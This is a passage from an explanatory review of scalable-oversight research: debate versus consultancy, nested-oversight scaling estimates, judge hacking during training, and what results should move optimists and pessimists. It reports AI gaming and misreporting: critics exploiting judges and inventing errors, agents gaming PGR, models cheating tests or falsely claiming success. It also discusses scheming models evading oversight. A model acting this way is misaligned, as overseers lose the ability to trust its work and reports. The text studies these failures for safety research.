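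When Carro and colleagues had people vote separately and weighted each vote by confidence, the accuracy of small groups rose from 46% before the debate to 65% afterwards. Among their AI judges, discussion mostly encouraged conformity. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had to agree, 54% of the judges in the minority after the debate changed their answers, compared with 5% of those in the majority.

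In panels of seven copies of the same model that didn't have to agree, minority judges also gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones (16.5% versus 8.6% of the time). Panels of different models with different personas did better, with minority judges giving up correct answers 11.1% of the time and wrong answers 27.8%. The researchers changed the models and personas together, so the results don't show which made the difference. Developers should probably collect separate votes from varied judges before allowing any discussion.

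### How success changes as the gap grows

The theorems don't give the chance that oversight works between a particular pair of models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate it. They treated oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and rated the players on the Elo scale familiar from chess. On this scale, the chance that a player beats an opponent is

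P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400)).

Two equally rated players each win half the time. A player rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time.

The study rated each model's overall ability with a general Elo score and its skill in the oversight game with a separate score. The researchers then fitted a line relating the two. Skill in the game rises with general ability, except at the bottom, where models are too weak to play properly, and at the top, where further ability no longer helps. The researchers first checked this approach on a modified version of Nim, a simple mathematical game.

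The oversight games were Mafia, in which a group tries to identify hidden opponents, a debate game, Backdoor Code, in which one side tries to catch a back door that the other has hidden in a program, and a strategy simulation called Wargames. Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to calculate the success of *nested* oversight. In this scheme, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. For a final system 400 general Elo points above the first overseer, they estimated these success rates:

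| Game | Estimated success of nested oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Success rates fell further with larger gaps. Debate did much better than the other games, but it still failed almost half the time, which is too often to safely supervise a dangerous system. Separate figures for each game are more useful than a single average because success depended heavily on the game, even at the same gap in general ability.

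Intermediate overseers help only if each overseer has a large enough advantage over an equally able system. Suppose that advantage is 400 points, so an overseer succeeds against an equally able system 91% of the time. Against a system 400 points stronger, it succeeds half the time. With a middle model halfway between them, each step succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, each step succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time. If overseers have no advantage over equally able systems, adding a middle model lowers the overall success rate across the same 400-point gap from 9% to 6%.

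These calculations rest on assumptions that become less certain as the gap grows. They assume that the fitted line continues beyond the models in the study, but nobody knows where the skill of a much stronger system would level off. The method also multiplies the success rates of the steps, which is correct only if failures at different steps are independent. If models from the same developer share a blind spot, one failure makes the next more likely. The method also assumes that a model that passes inspection will willingly act as overseer at the next step, which a model that deceived its inspector wouldn't do.

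The Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so it assumes that two weak models and two strong ones with the same gap in game skill will get the same result. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) investigates a similar question for training, whether the pace of judge hacking depends on the judge's own ability or on the gap between the judge and the model it trains. Between steps 101 and 150 of one of its runs, the judge accepted nearly every complete wrong answer and 97% of the wrong answers that broke off before the end. A rating from before training can't describe this contest because the model keeps learning while the judge stays the same.

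### An image game with adjustable pressure

A simpler experiment allows that pressure to be varied directly. The original debate paper included a game in which a judge tries to classify an image after seeing only a few of its pixels. In 2026, researchers rebuilt this game with a consultancy baseline. They divided each image into 36 cells. The AI players saw the whole image and chose which four cells to show the judge.

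In consultancy, one player names a class, such as the digit 7, and reveals the four cells that best support it. In debate, the first player names a class and an opponent reveals half the cells to undermine it. The players were search programs that could find the best possible moves against the judge, so poor training couldn't explain a bad result. The researchers could also weaken the players by having them choose at random from a larger share of the good moves.

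The first experiment used a judge trained on randomly chosen cells and then held fixed. As the consultant searched harder, accuracy fell on all six versions of the image sets, by 3.1% to 22.8%, but it stayed about the same under debate. At full strength, debate was 4.8% to 22.9% more accurate than consultancy.

But debate never beat a consultant with no skill at choosing cells by more than 2.9%. Using such a consultant amounts to averaging the judge's opinion over many random selections. The opponent mostly prevented damage from strong optimization and added little knowledge. The critic in Google DeepMind's training may have helped in the same way, because its clearest effect was to keep the judge reliable for longer.

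The judge then learned from the evidence that the players chose. The table gives the judge's accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, when it couldn't see which class a player had named. The last column is for a separately trained judge that saw cells chosen in the same way but didn't know which player had revealed each one. With four random cells, the original judge was right 60.6% of the time.

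| Protocol | Judge's accuracy | Accuracy without knowing who revealed what |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95.8% | |
| Debate, opponent only criticises, two turns | 92.3% | 87.0% |
| Debate, opponent only criticises, four turns | 85.2% | 73.7% |
| Debate, opponent names a class at the start, two turns | 58.4% | 57.9% |
| Debate, opponent names a class at the end, two turns | 87.8% | 86.8% |

Knowing who had revealed each cell helped the judge when the opponent only criticised, so the judge did learn something from the structure of the debate. Consultancy still did slightly better. Across the experiments with trained judges, debate was about as effective as consultancy.

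The fourth row shows how a small change in the rules can stop a debate from helping the judge. If the first player's class is hard to beat, the opponent does best by naming the same one. Their scores then cancel out, whichever cells the judge sees. The judge did no better than with random cells, even though the first player named the correct class 93.8% of the time. When the opponent had to wait until the end to name a class, both players had a reason to choose informative cells.

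This study is stronger evidence about exploiting a judge than about supervising complex reasoning. The theoretical case for debate depends on long arguments that the players can narrow down to one step, and four cells of an image don't form a long argument. The study does show that training the judge can remove debate's advantage over consultancy. Experimenters who use a fixed judge may therefore credit debate with settling harder questions when it is actually protecting against that judge's mistakes.

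### What a theorem can rescue

A method that failed in an experiment may still work if a theorem identifies a condition that the experiment didn't meet but a better system would. For example, Guan and Hou's estimator couldn't produce useful probabilities, but a more capable model may well be able to. The failure at OpenAI was even more useful because it exposed an unrealistic assumption about perfect players, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues replaced with weaker assumptions.

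This defence doesn't work if the condition will still fail when developers use the method. More capable debaters won't remove the misconceptions that human judges share, and may be better at finding them. A stronger model can't make the evidence for a claim independent if all of it comes from one source. In such cases, developers need a different protocol, or limits on the questions they use the current one to settle.

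Every real experiment violates some assumption of a theorem about ideal players, so researchers should check the important conditions before they run the debates. Guan and Hou suggest first checking that the final verdicts are stable and the subclaims make sense, then training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate. Researchers would introduce arguments with deliberately hidden flaws only after joint training works. If the honest side still lost, supporters of the protocol could not blame a noisy reward or a poorly trained estimator.

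## Whether the results count against the agenda or against its proxies

Supporters of scalable oversight can answer almost any discouraging result by pointing out that the experiment used a proxy. This is true, since nobody has yet tested people overseeing an AI system far more capable than they are. The strength of this answer depends partly on what the agenda claims, and supporters differ on that.

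### Two versions of the agenda

Richard Ngo's *AGI safety career advice* (2023) recommends scalable oversight as one of the most promising areas of alignment research. A commenter on the post asked whether researchers believe that debate will work for long enough to help people make progress towards an alignment solution, or that it is a plausible basis for such a solution. The commenter thought the second belief was fairly clearly false and was less sure about the first.

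The commenter was very probably Joe Collman, a critic of much current alignment research. Collman makes the same distinction in *All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies* when discussing Google DeepMind's 2024 debate study, separating whether debate can work for arbitrarily powerful systems from whether it can help people automate alignment research safely.

The distinction applies to other oversight methods too. In the weak version of the agenda, they improve supervision enough to be useful for a time, while in the strong version they can be the basis for aligning systems far more capable than humans.

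*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* describes something close to the weak version as the AI companies' best current plan. Developers would extend methods like RLHF as far as possible, use AI systems to help them supervise, and then get minimally aligned systems to help with alignment research. Oversight has to work only until that research produces something better.

The weak version may hold for some kinds of research and not for others. *Can we safely automate alignment research* predicts that evaluation will be harder for conceptual work, which people can often test only by thinking about it. It also predicts that automated experimental research will help a great deal with the rest of alignment research, partly by improving oversight methods. A method that makes people better at checking experiments could therefore be valuable even if it didn't help them judge a new theory.

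Not everyone accepts the division. One reply to the 2023 comment defined an alignment solution as anything that aligns a system which can then align its successor. Under that definition, a method that is useful for long enough counts as a solution. Rohin Shah, a co-author of both Google DeepMind debate studies, told Collman that he usually thinks about scaling debate until AI makes human researchers obsolete, rather than all the way to superintelligence. He also finds it plausible that such schemes could go further if powerful AI systems eventually take over as judges. The 2023 commenter objected that nobody has a principled way to tell how far debate can go before it becomes dangerous. This matters for the weak version because a developer relying on a temporary method needs to know when to stop using it.

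Collman doubts that debate addresses the problem of scheming models, which hide their real aims. Fabien Roger replied that debate is probably adequate against schemers slightly smarter than people when no single mistake is disastrous. He wrote that even a schemer has to argue as convincingly as it can on most questions, because training would remove any other behaviour. He made an exception for tasks where the model rarely comes across good arguments during training.

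### One null result, two meanings

A null result is a finding of no clear effect. In Google DeepMind's 2024 study, for example, the most informative judges gained little or nothing from debate when no information was hidden from them. A developer considering debate for labeling answers that year would have had good reason to take this seriously, since the judges in the study were among those a developer could use. The result is evidence against the weak version for models of that generation.

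A failure with GPT-3.5 is much weaker evidence against the strong version, which concerns judges and debaters that don't exist yet. If debate helps only judges above some level of ability, such a failure is almost as likely when the strong version is true as when it is false.

Successes differ in the same way. Google DeepMind's training result supports the weak version, because a developer could plausibly use last year's model to judge this year's. It provides much less evidence about a system whose arguments no available judge can follow.

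Some failures are worse for the strong version. Suppose human judges share a false belief about a few topics. A developer can tolerate this if debaters seldom find those topics, or if the developer can keep debates away from them. A far more capable debater would be better at steering the discussion toward those topics, so the strong version needs a remedy for the false belief itself.

The two versions also need different kinds of evidence. The weak version is true if one method helps in one important setting. Even after many protocols have failed, another could succeed, and one clear success would settle the matter for that setting. The strong version requires a method to keep working through many generations of more capable models. A single failure could refute it for that method, though the most convincing failure would involve a system nobody has built. No number of successes with present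 models could confirm it.

### How far a result should move belief

How much a result should change somebody's mind depends on how probable it was if the claim is true, compared with how probable it was if the claim is false. In terms of odds,

new odds = old odds × P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if the claim is false).

This example starts from a 50% probability that debate improves oversight. The table uses invented probabilities to show how the calculation works.

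| Result | Probability if debate works | Probability if it doesn't | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gain in a small inference-time test | 0.7 | 0.9 | 44% |
| A gain in the same test | 0.3 | 0.1 | 75% |
| A clear failure in a well-run training test | 0.2 | 0.7 | 22% |

For the first row, the calculation is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 0.44. Belief falls only slightly because a small test would probably find nothing even if debate worked. The training test is closer to how developers would use debate, so a clear failure there would be surprising if the claim were true. Belief therefore falls further, to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 0.22.

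By the same arithmetic, one null result can lower belief in the weak version of the agenda much more than belief in the strong version. Suppose a null has a probability of 0.9 if either version is false, 0.4 if the weak version is true, and 0.85 if the strong version is true. If we start with even odds on each version, the null lowers belief in the weak version to 31% and belief in the strong version to 49%.

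In the first two rows of the table, a null lowers belief by six points and a success raises it by 25. The changes differ in size because a test that usually fails is informative mainly when it succeeds. According to Shah, Ought deliberately looked for such experiments. But treating each null as negligible is a mistake, because small drops add up. Five independent nulls with the probabilities in the first row would leave belief at about 22%, the same as one clear failure in the training test.

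In practice, null results are seldom independent. Parrish and colleagues ran both the one-turn and two-turn debate experiments, using the same kind of stories and similarly hurried readers. If the time limit caused the first failure, it probably caused the second, so together they should count as less evidence than two independent results.

The asymmetry also depends on successes being rare when a method is useless, and a weak baseline removes it. If debate had a 25% chance, rather than 10%, of beating the baseline even when it didn't improve oversight, a success would raise belief only to 55% and a null would lower it only to 48%. Consultancy is a weak baseline when the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time. Debate can beat it easily, so only a large loss should change anyone's belief much.

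### Small experiments and missed effects

Researchers have to estimate most of these probabilities by judgment, but they can calculate an experiment's *power*, which is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists.

Suppose debate raises a judge's accuracy from 75% to 80%, and an experimenter compares two separate groups of judgments, one with debate and one without. At the usual 5% significance threshold, the number needed in each group for 80% power is roughly

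n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.75)² ≈ 1,090,

or about 1,100. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the desired power. The largest condition in Carro and colleagues' study of human judges had 127 people. With two groups of that size, the experimenter would detect this five-point rise only about 16% of the time.

Power also determines how strongly a null result counts against a gain from debate. If debate adds five points, the chance of missing the gain is 84% with 127 judgments per group and 20% with 1,100. If debate adds nothing, the chance of finding no significant gain is about 97.5% in either experiment. Someone who began at even odds would put the probability of the five-point gain at 46% after a null result in the small experiment, and at 17% after one in the large experiment.

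An experiment needs fewer judgments if the same judges answer the same questions with and without debate, because differences in difficulty then affect both conditions. Repeating a question many times helps less than it seems to. The 2024 Google DeepMind study used about five million calls to language models, but each of its nine sets contained only 128 questions.

These percentages concern only one judge's gain on one kind of question. A null result from a large enough experiment can almost rule out that gain, but it still leaves the agenda open, because supporters can argue that the judge or the kind of question was unsuitable.

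### The case for blaming the proxies

Supporters have at least four good reasons to expect failures today even if the agenda is right.

The models may be too weak for debate, which requires players who can find flaws and a judge who can follow the explanation. Guan and Hou's one-billion-parameter models hardly learned the game, and a judge that summarises a critic's claims without checking them can't get much from an argument. Better models might not have these limits.

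A task may be too easy or too simple to show a method's advantage. The model in the Wells experiment had largely mastered its problems before training, as Kenton and colleagues point out, so its critic may have had few real errors to find. Sudhir and colleagues ran debates of different lengths on 100 school mathematics questions and found that the number of turns made no significant difference. They point out that in the original theory of debate, extra turns help only with much more complex problems. That theory would therefore predict a null result on school mathematics.

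Researchers may also be testing at the wrong stage. Most of the debates used models not trained to win them. Kenton and colleagues argue that the main benefit of debate emerges during training, because debate keeps the judge reliable while the model looks for ways to exploit the judge. An inference-time test can't detect this benefit because it involves no training pressure on the judge.

Finally, the gap between judge and debater may be artificial. A judge who can't see a story, use a calculator or reason in writing lacks only that one thing, so the result may depend more on the handicap than on the method being tested. For example, a model that researchers have stopped from reasoning in writing can't check a calculation carefully, but a human judge who is less capable than the debaters could still have plenty of time to check a single step.

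Each of these reasons makes a null result more likely even if the agenda is sound, so such a result should count as weaker evidence against it. This defence is strongest for early inference-time tests with small models, where all four reasons can apply at once.

### The same doubts apply to successes

If a null result is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, then so is a success, because the two probabilities add up to one in either case. Someone who thinks the proxies are too poor for failures to count therefore can't become more optimistic when an experiment succeeds. They can say that a particular experiment was much more likely to fail than to succeed even if the method works, but then the failure must still lower their belief a little.

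Each reason to discount a failure has a matching reason to discount a success. Debate may fail in an experiment because today's models argue badly for the truth, but it may also succeed because they are bad at deceiving a judge. Sudhir and colleagues found that debate rewarded honest answers over dishonest ones more than any other protocol they tested, and that its advantage grew with the debaters' ability. This is encouraging, though it comes from a small demonstration with one judge model. As they acknowledge, the result also assumes that current models can imitate a misaligned system reasonably well when told to, and a method that succeeds on such tests may work only where people already know the answers.

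Artificial gaps can also make a method look better than it is. Quotations from a hidden text can make debate seem more effective than it would if the judge lacked understanding rather than access to the text. Success against a small critic is also no better evidence of what a capable critic would do than failure with a small one.

Collman worries about successful results because he expects that, before debate research produces an approach that really works, it will produce one that appears to work and then fails catastrophically. In that case, a good result on a proxy could do harm by persuading developers to rely on the method. Shah replied that he didn't see why this wouldn't count against all alignment work. That is a reasonable reply to the suggestion that debate research makes people less safe, but developers still need to ask how similar the test was to the situation in which they want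 to use the method.

The strong version might be true even if nobody can test it yet. In a separate discussion, Collman made the general point that being unfalsifiable in practice shows only that a claim is hard to check. People should still be wary of being very confident in such a claim, and this applies equally to pessimists who are sure that debate will fail with superhuman systems.

### Three questions to ask of an excuse

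An explanation that attributes a failure to flaws in the experiment is more credible if someone gave it before the result was known. An experiment has many imperfections, and once it has failed, researchers can nearly always find one that could have caused the failure.

The explanation should also predict where the method will work. "The models were too weak" predicts very little without some idea of how strong they need to be. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* does better, because it proposes that developers check before using debate whether the critic is a better classifier than the judge and whether the judge will verify the critic's claims. If both conditions hold and debate still doesn't help, that would count against the explanation.

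The prediction still has to be tested on new cases, because the researchers worked out the condition from the same five pairings of models that it explains.

The argument that the experiments tested the wrong stage is probably the best example of a fair defence so far, because it gave researchers something specific to test and at least one team then found supporting evidence. In 2024, Google DeepMind's team acknowledged that inference-time debates were a proxy for trained ones, and in 2026 many of the same researchers found a gain from training. However, the earlier team had also taken one of its own results as a mildly negative sign for training, and the judge in the Wells experiment became less reliable as training went on.

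Other defences do less well.

Ought often couldn't tell whether decomposition had failed or the task was badly chosen. Stuhlmüller gave this explanation more than two years after the experiments ended, and he didn't say which tasks would have suited the method. His explanation may well be accurate, but no later failure could have contradicted it, so it does little to restore confidence in decomposition.

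Before the two-turn debates, Bowman expected several turns to be more forgiving of a hurried judge, and Christiano expected several turns to be enough for these questions. Two turns didn't help, and Bowman then limited his pessimism to this task and to debates with so little time and discussion. Longer debates later succeeded, but the experimenters had also hidden the stories from the judges, so those results don't show whether more time and discussion made the difference.

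Burns and colleagues suggested that the PGR is low in reward modelling because human preferences aren't very salient to the model. If so, making them more salient should raise the PGR. Extra training on conversations did raise it, but the gain was limited and the extra text may have revealed some of the answers. This defence is better than Ought's because the experiment could have counted against it.

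The easy problems in the Wells experiment could also explain why its critic learned to exploit the judge. But this explanation comes after the fact, and the critic trained by Kenton and colleagues also exploited its judge on harder problems until they limited its words. Easy problems may make the exploitation worse, but using harder ones doesn't prevent it.

### Failures that better proxies won't remove

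Some of the failures probably come from the proxies rather than the agenda. Larger models will replace the small ones that can't learn the rules of a debate. Language models can complete a tree of questions that took Ought's participants months in a matter of minutes, and researchers can replace a benchmark whose tests are wrong.

Other failures come from the method or from people, and more capable debaters could make them worse. For example, the critic tends to attack correct answers because a rule rewards it whenever the judge rejects a solution, and instructions to be fair didn't prevent this in the Google DeepMind study. In a further test, Kenton and colleagues handicapped the judge and instructed the critic to mislead it. The critic invented arithmetic errors, the judge accepted them, and training never corrected the behaviour.

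The generator's answers still improved about as much as they did with an ordinary critic, so the outcome for the developer was less bad than this sounds. A better judge would also catch more invented errors. If each generation of models judges the next, the gap between judge and critic may stay about the same size, and limits on the critic might continue to work. That would be enough for the weak version. The strong version requires a reason to think the judge will keep up with the critic, and so far no experiment has provided one.

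Better models also won't remove mistakes that people share. They might help with evidence that a judge can understand only as a whole. A capable debater might explain how the scattered clues in a film review fit together, but the judge would then have to trust an explanation it couldn't fully check. Ought's format of short quotations ruled out such explanations.

The low PGR in reward modelling may partly persist. Better methods have already raised it above the original 10%, so that figure was not a fixed limit. But if salience explains the low PGR, it may be even lower on superhuman tasks, because they can involve concepts that nobody has written about.

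The more closely a proxy resembles the oversight of superhuman AI, the less likely anyone is to have the correct answers needed to tune the method being tested. Kenton and colleagues needed care and several attempts to balance their debate game, and they could tell whether it was working because they knew the correct answers. Burns and colleagues and Anthropic's agents also used correct answers to choose methods or settings. Even the weak version depends on solving this problem, because a developer who wants to use debate on open-ended research next year will have to choose a word limit for the critic without knowing which solutions are right.

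## Which results would move optimists and pessimists

Rohin Shah, who leads work on the alignment and safety of artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, thinks ordinary alignment methods will probably prevent a catastrophe. But in an interview recorded in December 2025 for 80,000 Hours, he told Rob Wiblin that these methods' success with current systems is not much evidence about how well they will work on superhuman ones. He originally worried that people would struggle to follow a superhuman system's arguments, and current systems don't yet pose that problem.

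Pessimists say much the same. The two sides disagree more about the future, in particular about whether oversight failures will show up early enough to fix and whether developers can avoid depending on tasks that nobody can check.

### Oversight as a question of cost

Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the original paper on Iterated Amplification, thinks people focus too much on AI actions that no human could ever understand. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), he argues that the more central case is an AI system that takes many actions, each of which a person could eventually understand, but only by spending far more time than the developer can spare. A reply under the post gives the example of an AI agent that adds a feature to a program, tests it and submits the change. A reviewer must decide how good the change is and whether it hides a vulnerability.

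Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents submit 2,000 changes, 20 of them harmful, and the developer can pay for 2,000 hours of review. A full audit takes 40 hours and catches 95% of harmful changes, so the developer can audit only 50 changes and should expect to catch less than one harmful change. If an oversight method lets a reviewer check a change in one hour and catch 60% of the harmful ones, reviewers can check every change on the same budget and catch 12. Eight still get through, which is a serious problem if a single one could cause a catastrophe.

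On this view, researchers can measure progress because they can still produce a few correct labels themselves, at great expense. Judges who are short of time are also a realistic proxy. The null results Parrish and colleagues got with hurried readers therefore count more against this version of the agenda than against hopes for judging superhuman arguments.

Shlegeris most wants to know how efficiently very capable models learn from each label. If they need far fewer labels than today's models, developers can spend much more on each one. He also asks how the quality of oversight changes with spending, for example when searching code for back doors. He doesn't name a result that would change his mind, but he would presumably be less hopeful if large models still needed huge numbers of labels. He accepts that his distinction disappears for sufficiently subtle actions, because checking even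 one would cost more than the whole project.

### What Google DeepMind's team expects

In a message that Stein-Perlman published, Shah wrote that debate aims to "provide a reward signal that the AI cannot hack". He hoped this would reduce reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developers wanted, and probably scheming too. A commenter replied that the most important benefit was more useful AI. Shah answered that he was quite uncertain how much bad reward signals encourage scheming, but thought the effect could be large.

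In their 2026 post, Kenton and colleagues describe how this might happen. A coding agent could learn to pass tests by changing them. If training rewards enough behaviour like this, the model might learn a general habit of acting as if the ends justify the means. The team sees preventing this as the main benefit of debate, more than training on datasets about honesty.

They also predict that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless something in the training prevents it. A judge that stayed reliable through long training without a critic would be evidence against this prediction. That result would be good news for developers, even though it would weaken the case for debate.

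In 2024 the team called its inference-time results weakly promising and hoped that training would improve both the model's skill and the judge's accuracy. In the 2026 experiments the model's answers improved, but the judge's reliability mostly held steady for longer instead of rising.

Shah expects researchers to see many oversight problems in advance and have time to work on them. He concedes that a misaligned system might behave well until it is powerful enough to take over, so oversight methods have to keep working past that point. We can infer that a serious oversight failure without earlier signs would be strong evidence against his view. The failure of a single debate protocol should change his view much less, since he has said he tends to be more excited about techniques with a broad argument behind them, even before anyone has found a compelling use.

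### What Leike has conceded

In 2023 Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led a new team at OpenAI that planned to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years. In the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023), Leike explains that the team would first build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then use it to solve the rest of the problem.

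Leike, who now works at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that he was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been. His *Alignment is not solved* (2026) relies largely on automated audits, in which one model tries to make another misbehave and a third scores the result. In these audits, Anthropic's models became much better aligned between May and November 2025. Earlier that year, models that lied and cheated on coding tests had made him so nervous that he wrote an internal memo, which he says "didn't age well". Since evidence has changed his mind before, he would presumably become less optimistic if misbehaviour rose again as reinforcement learning grows.

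In the same post, Leike concedes that Anthropic's scalable oversight researchers spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria for a good answer. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which they had labels don't benefit from reasoning, which left their techniques with little to improve. If so, the problem was the proxy tasks rather than the techniques. Researchers could check this with a fuzzy task on which reasoning clearly helps and for which somebody has reliable answers. If the techniques still did nothing there, the explanation would be wrong.

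Leike also says that alignment is still on "easy mode", because people can read and understand what the models produce. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, similarly describes most current models as pretty well aligned.

### What would move the doubters

In a 2024 exchange about Google DeepMind's debate study, Collman accepted that debate might help people automate alignment research safely. But he didn't expect more than a tenfold speedup in the most important alignment research from systems too weak to cause a catastrophe. Developers would then still be under pressure to build stronger systems and would need to predict when their oversight would fail, but he knew of no research likely to make that possible.

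He guessed there was perhaps a 25% chance that a low-risk way exists to use AI assistants to solve alignment without a huge slowdown in AI development. Even 10% seemed too high to him for the chance that people would also find it and carry it out.

Better benchmark scores would do little to change his mind. He wanted either a principled reason to believe that any failure of the plan would be safe, or an argument that debate gives clearer warnings than other methods. He also said that if there were 25 years to get things right, he would favour most practical approaches, including debate.

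Fabien Roger argued that some research could show when debate would fail. He suggested training AI systems to sabotage research in fields similar to alignment, then checking whether the countermeasures catch the sabotage.

*Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* raises the chicken-and-egg problem that developers need trustworthy AI help to find out whether an AI system is trustworthy. The post suggests using such help cautiously, by deploying a system only if people working alone and people with AI assistance both conclude that it is safe. This rule protects developers from being talked out of a correct suspicion, but not from a flaw that both groups miss.

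*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, is the most detailed recent warning. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate. They still list scalable oversight as one of two leading ways to train AI for hard fuzzy tasks, alongside training on easier tasks and relying on generalisation. But they doubt that existing protocols are ready for one use, delegating alignment research to AI.

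### Why delegated alignment research needs a different test

The plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine begins with an AI agent that isn't scheming. People and many copies of the agent research how to align its successor, then combine the results into an estimate of the probability that the successor isn't scheming. If the risk looks low enough, the developer deploys the successor, which helps assess the next system, and people do less of the work each time.

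This could fail even if no agent ever schemes. Agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss, because training removes the ones reviewers catch. Some mistakes may also be unlike human ones. An agent might put a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Models already misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time, according to developer figures cited by Bowkis and colleagues.

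Scientists often make mistakes, and most fields recover from them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an aether carried light waves, until Michelson and Morley's experiments and later special relativity forced them to give up the idea. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance, because they could learn that a safety estimate was wrong only after somebody had deployed a dangerous system.

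Combining the evidence is a separate problem, even if every individual result is sound. Suppose ten papers each test whether a model is scheming. A model that isn't scheming always passes, and a scheming one passes each test half the time. Someone who starts at 50% and treats the ten passes as independent would put the probability of scheming at

1 / (1 + 2^10) ≈ 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten papers share a false assumption, in which case a scheming model passes every test. The chance that it passes all ten is then 0.9 / 1,024 + 0.1, or about 0.101, and the probability of scheming is

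0.101 / (1 + 0.101) ≈ 9%.

These invented numbers show how one shared assumption can make the risk about 90 times higher than it seems. More papers of the same kind would hardly reduce the 9%. Bowkis and colleagues say existing oversight protocols don't combine correlated evidence satisfactorily. Ordinary debate breaks a claim into a deductive argument, whereas a safety assessment has to weigh probabilities that depend on one another.

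Leike gives the best reply to this concern, although he wrote it before the paper appeared. He argues that automated alignment research may not require success on hard fuzzy tasks, because researchers have already made much of the field measurable. They can score weak-to-strong training by PGR and production models by automated audits, and write and refine rubrics for other areas. A model that lacks research taste could try many ideas, filter the findings and repeat the most interesting experiments. Alignment researchers could also follow the work of a human-level automated researcher, since it would be in their own field.

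This is convincing for research engineering, but less so for judging what the results mean. Claude already wrote almost all of the team's research code in early 2026, according to Leike. But a PGR can only be computed from correct labels, and the agents that Anthropic asked to improve one found several ways to game it. Deciding whether a better audit score means a safer model is a fuzzy task. A reader replying to Leike adds that even writing research code involves many such judgments, including what to plot and which patterns to report. Repeating an experiment won't remove a mistake that all copies of the model make.

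Leike says that decisions based on taste take up only a small part of researchers' time. That is a good reason to expect automation to save a lot of time, but those decisions can still determine whether the rest of the work is useful. Until oversight has worked on tasks without checkable answers, developers who delegate alignment research to AI should have people interpret the results, even though people will sometimes get it wrong.

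### Six results and how much they should matter

The table concerns the claim that oversight will become good enough for people to delegate alignment research to AI safely. "Optimists" means people who reason like Shah and Leike, and "pessimists" means people who reason like Collman or Bowkis and colleagues. The update sizes are inferences from their stated positions. A small update changes the odds by a factor of less than 1.5, a moderate one by 1.5 to 3, and a large one by more than 3. A moderate upward update would move someone from 50% to between 60% and 75%.

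| Test | If it succeeds | If it fails | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate training improves answers that nobody can check at the time but later evidence settles | Optimists: moderate rise. Pessimists: large rise | Optimists: moderate fall. Pessimists: small fall | It is the closest test to delegated research |
| Debate's gain holds as the debaters improve and the judge stays the same | Optimists: small rise. Pessimists: moderate rise | Optimists: moderate fall. Pessimists: small fall | Pessimists already expect judges to fall behind |
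| The judge stays reliable in much longer training without word limits | Both: moderate rise | Both: small fall | Critics have already beaten judges without limits |
| A weak-to-strong method improves a production model | Both: small rise | Optimists: moderate fall. Pessimists: small fall | Leike counts PGR among the measures that can guide automated research |
| Trained human judges stay accurate against debaters optimized to persuade them | Optimists: small rise. Pessimists: moderate rise | Optimists: moderate fall. Pessimists: small fall | People still have to audit AI judges |
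| Reviewers find errors planted in AI-written research | Both: small rise | Optimists: large fall. Pessimists: moderate fall | Planted errors are probably easier to find than errors that survive training |

For the first test, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems that scientists solved after the model's training cutoff. The answers are known, but neither the model nor the judge has seen them. Using older models would give researchers more such problems to choose from. Researchers should compare the debate-trained model with one trained by the same judge without a critic, because an improvement over the untrained model could come from the critic or from the judge's training alone.

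Problems that scientists have since solved may be easier to judge than those that remain open, which is the main weakness of using them as tests. Bowkis and colleagues also propose tasks that experts find easy to judge and non-experts find hard, which is a form of sandwiching. Success on both kinds of task would be much more convincing than success on one.

Prompted debates already provide some evidence on the second test. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate when the judges couldn't see the text, but made little difference on tasks with nothing hidden. Future experiments should score the judge separately on questions the stronger model gets wrong, since overall accuracy can rise just because the model is right more often. A shrinking gain would matter less to optimists if each generation of models judged the next, because the judge wouldn't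 stay the same. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* offers one way to plan such comparisons across many pairs of models.

Succeeding in the third test would probably require replacing the word limits with a new rule. Kenton and colleagues suggest that other protocols, or rules in the judge's prompt, might stop the critic from exploiting the judge. Researchers would also have to report how accurate the answers are, since a judge can stay reliable while the model learns nothing.

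If the fourth test produced another failure like the one on Claude Sonnet 4, this time with the model allowed to reason before answering, it would be much harder to blame the way researchers asked for the model's preferences.

The fifth test would check an expectation Roger stated in 2024. He thought that, with enough training as a judge, he could reach a much better verdict by listening to two people far smarter than him than by reasoning alone. Bowkis and colleagues suggest carefully chosen and trained judges, better interfaces and structured deliberation, but expect these to be insufficient. The 2023 study with experienced debaters gives Roger's view some support. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about that study, reports that the judges were also better calibrated in debate than in consultancy, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. It also notes that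 the study covered only one domain.

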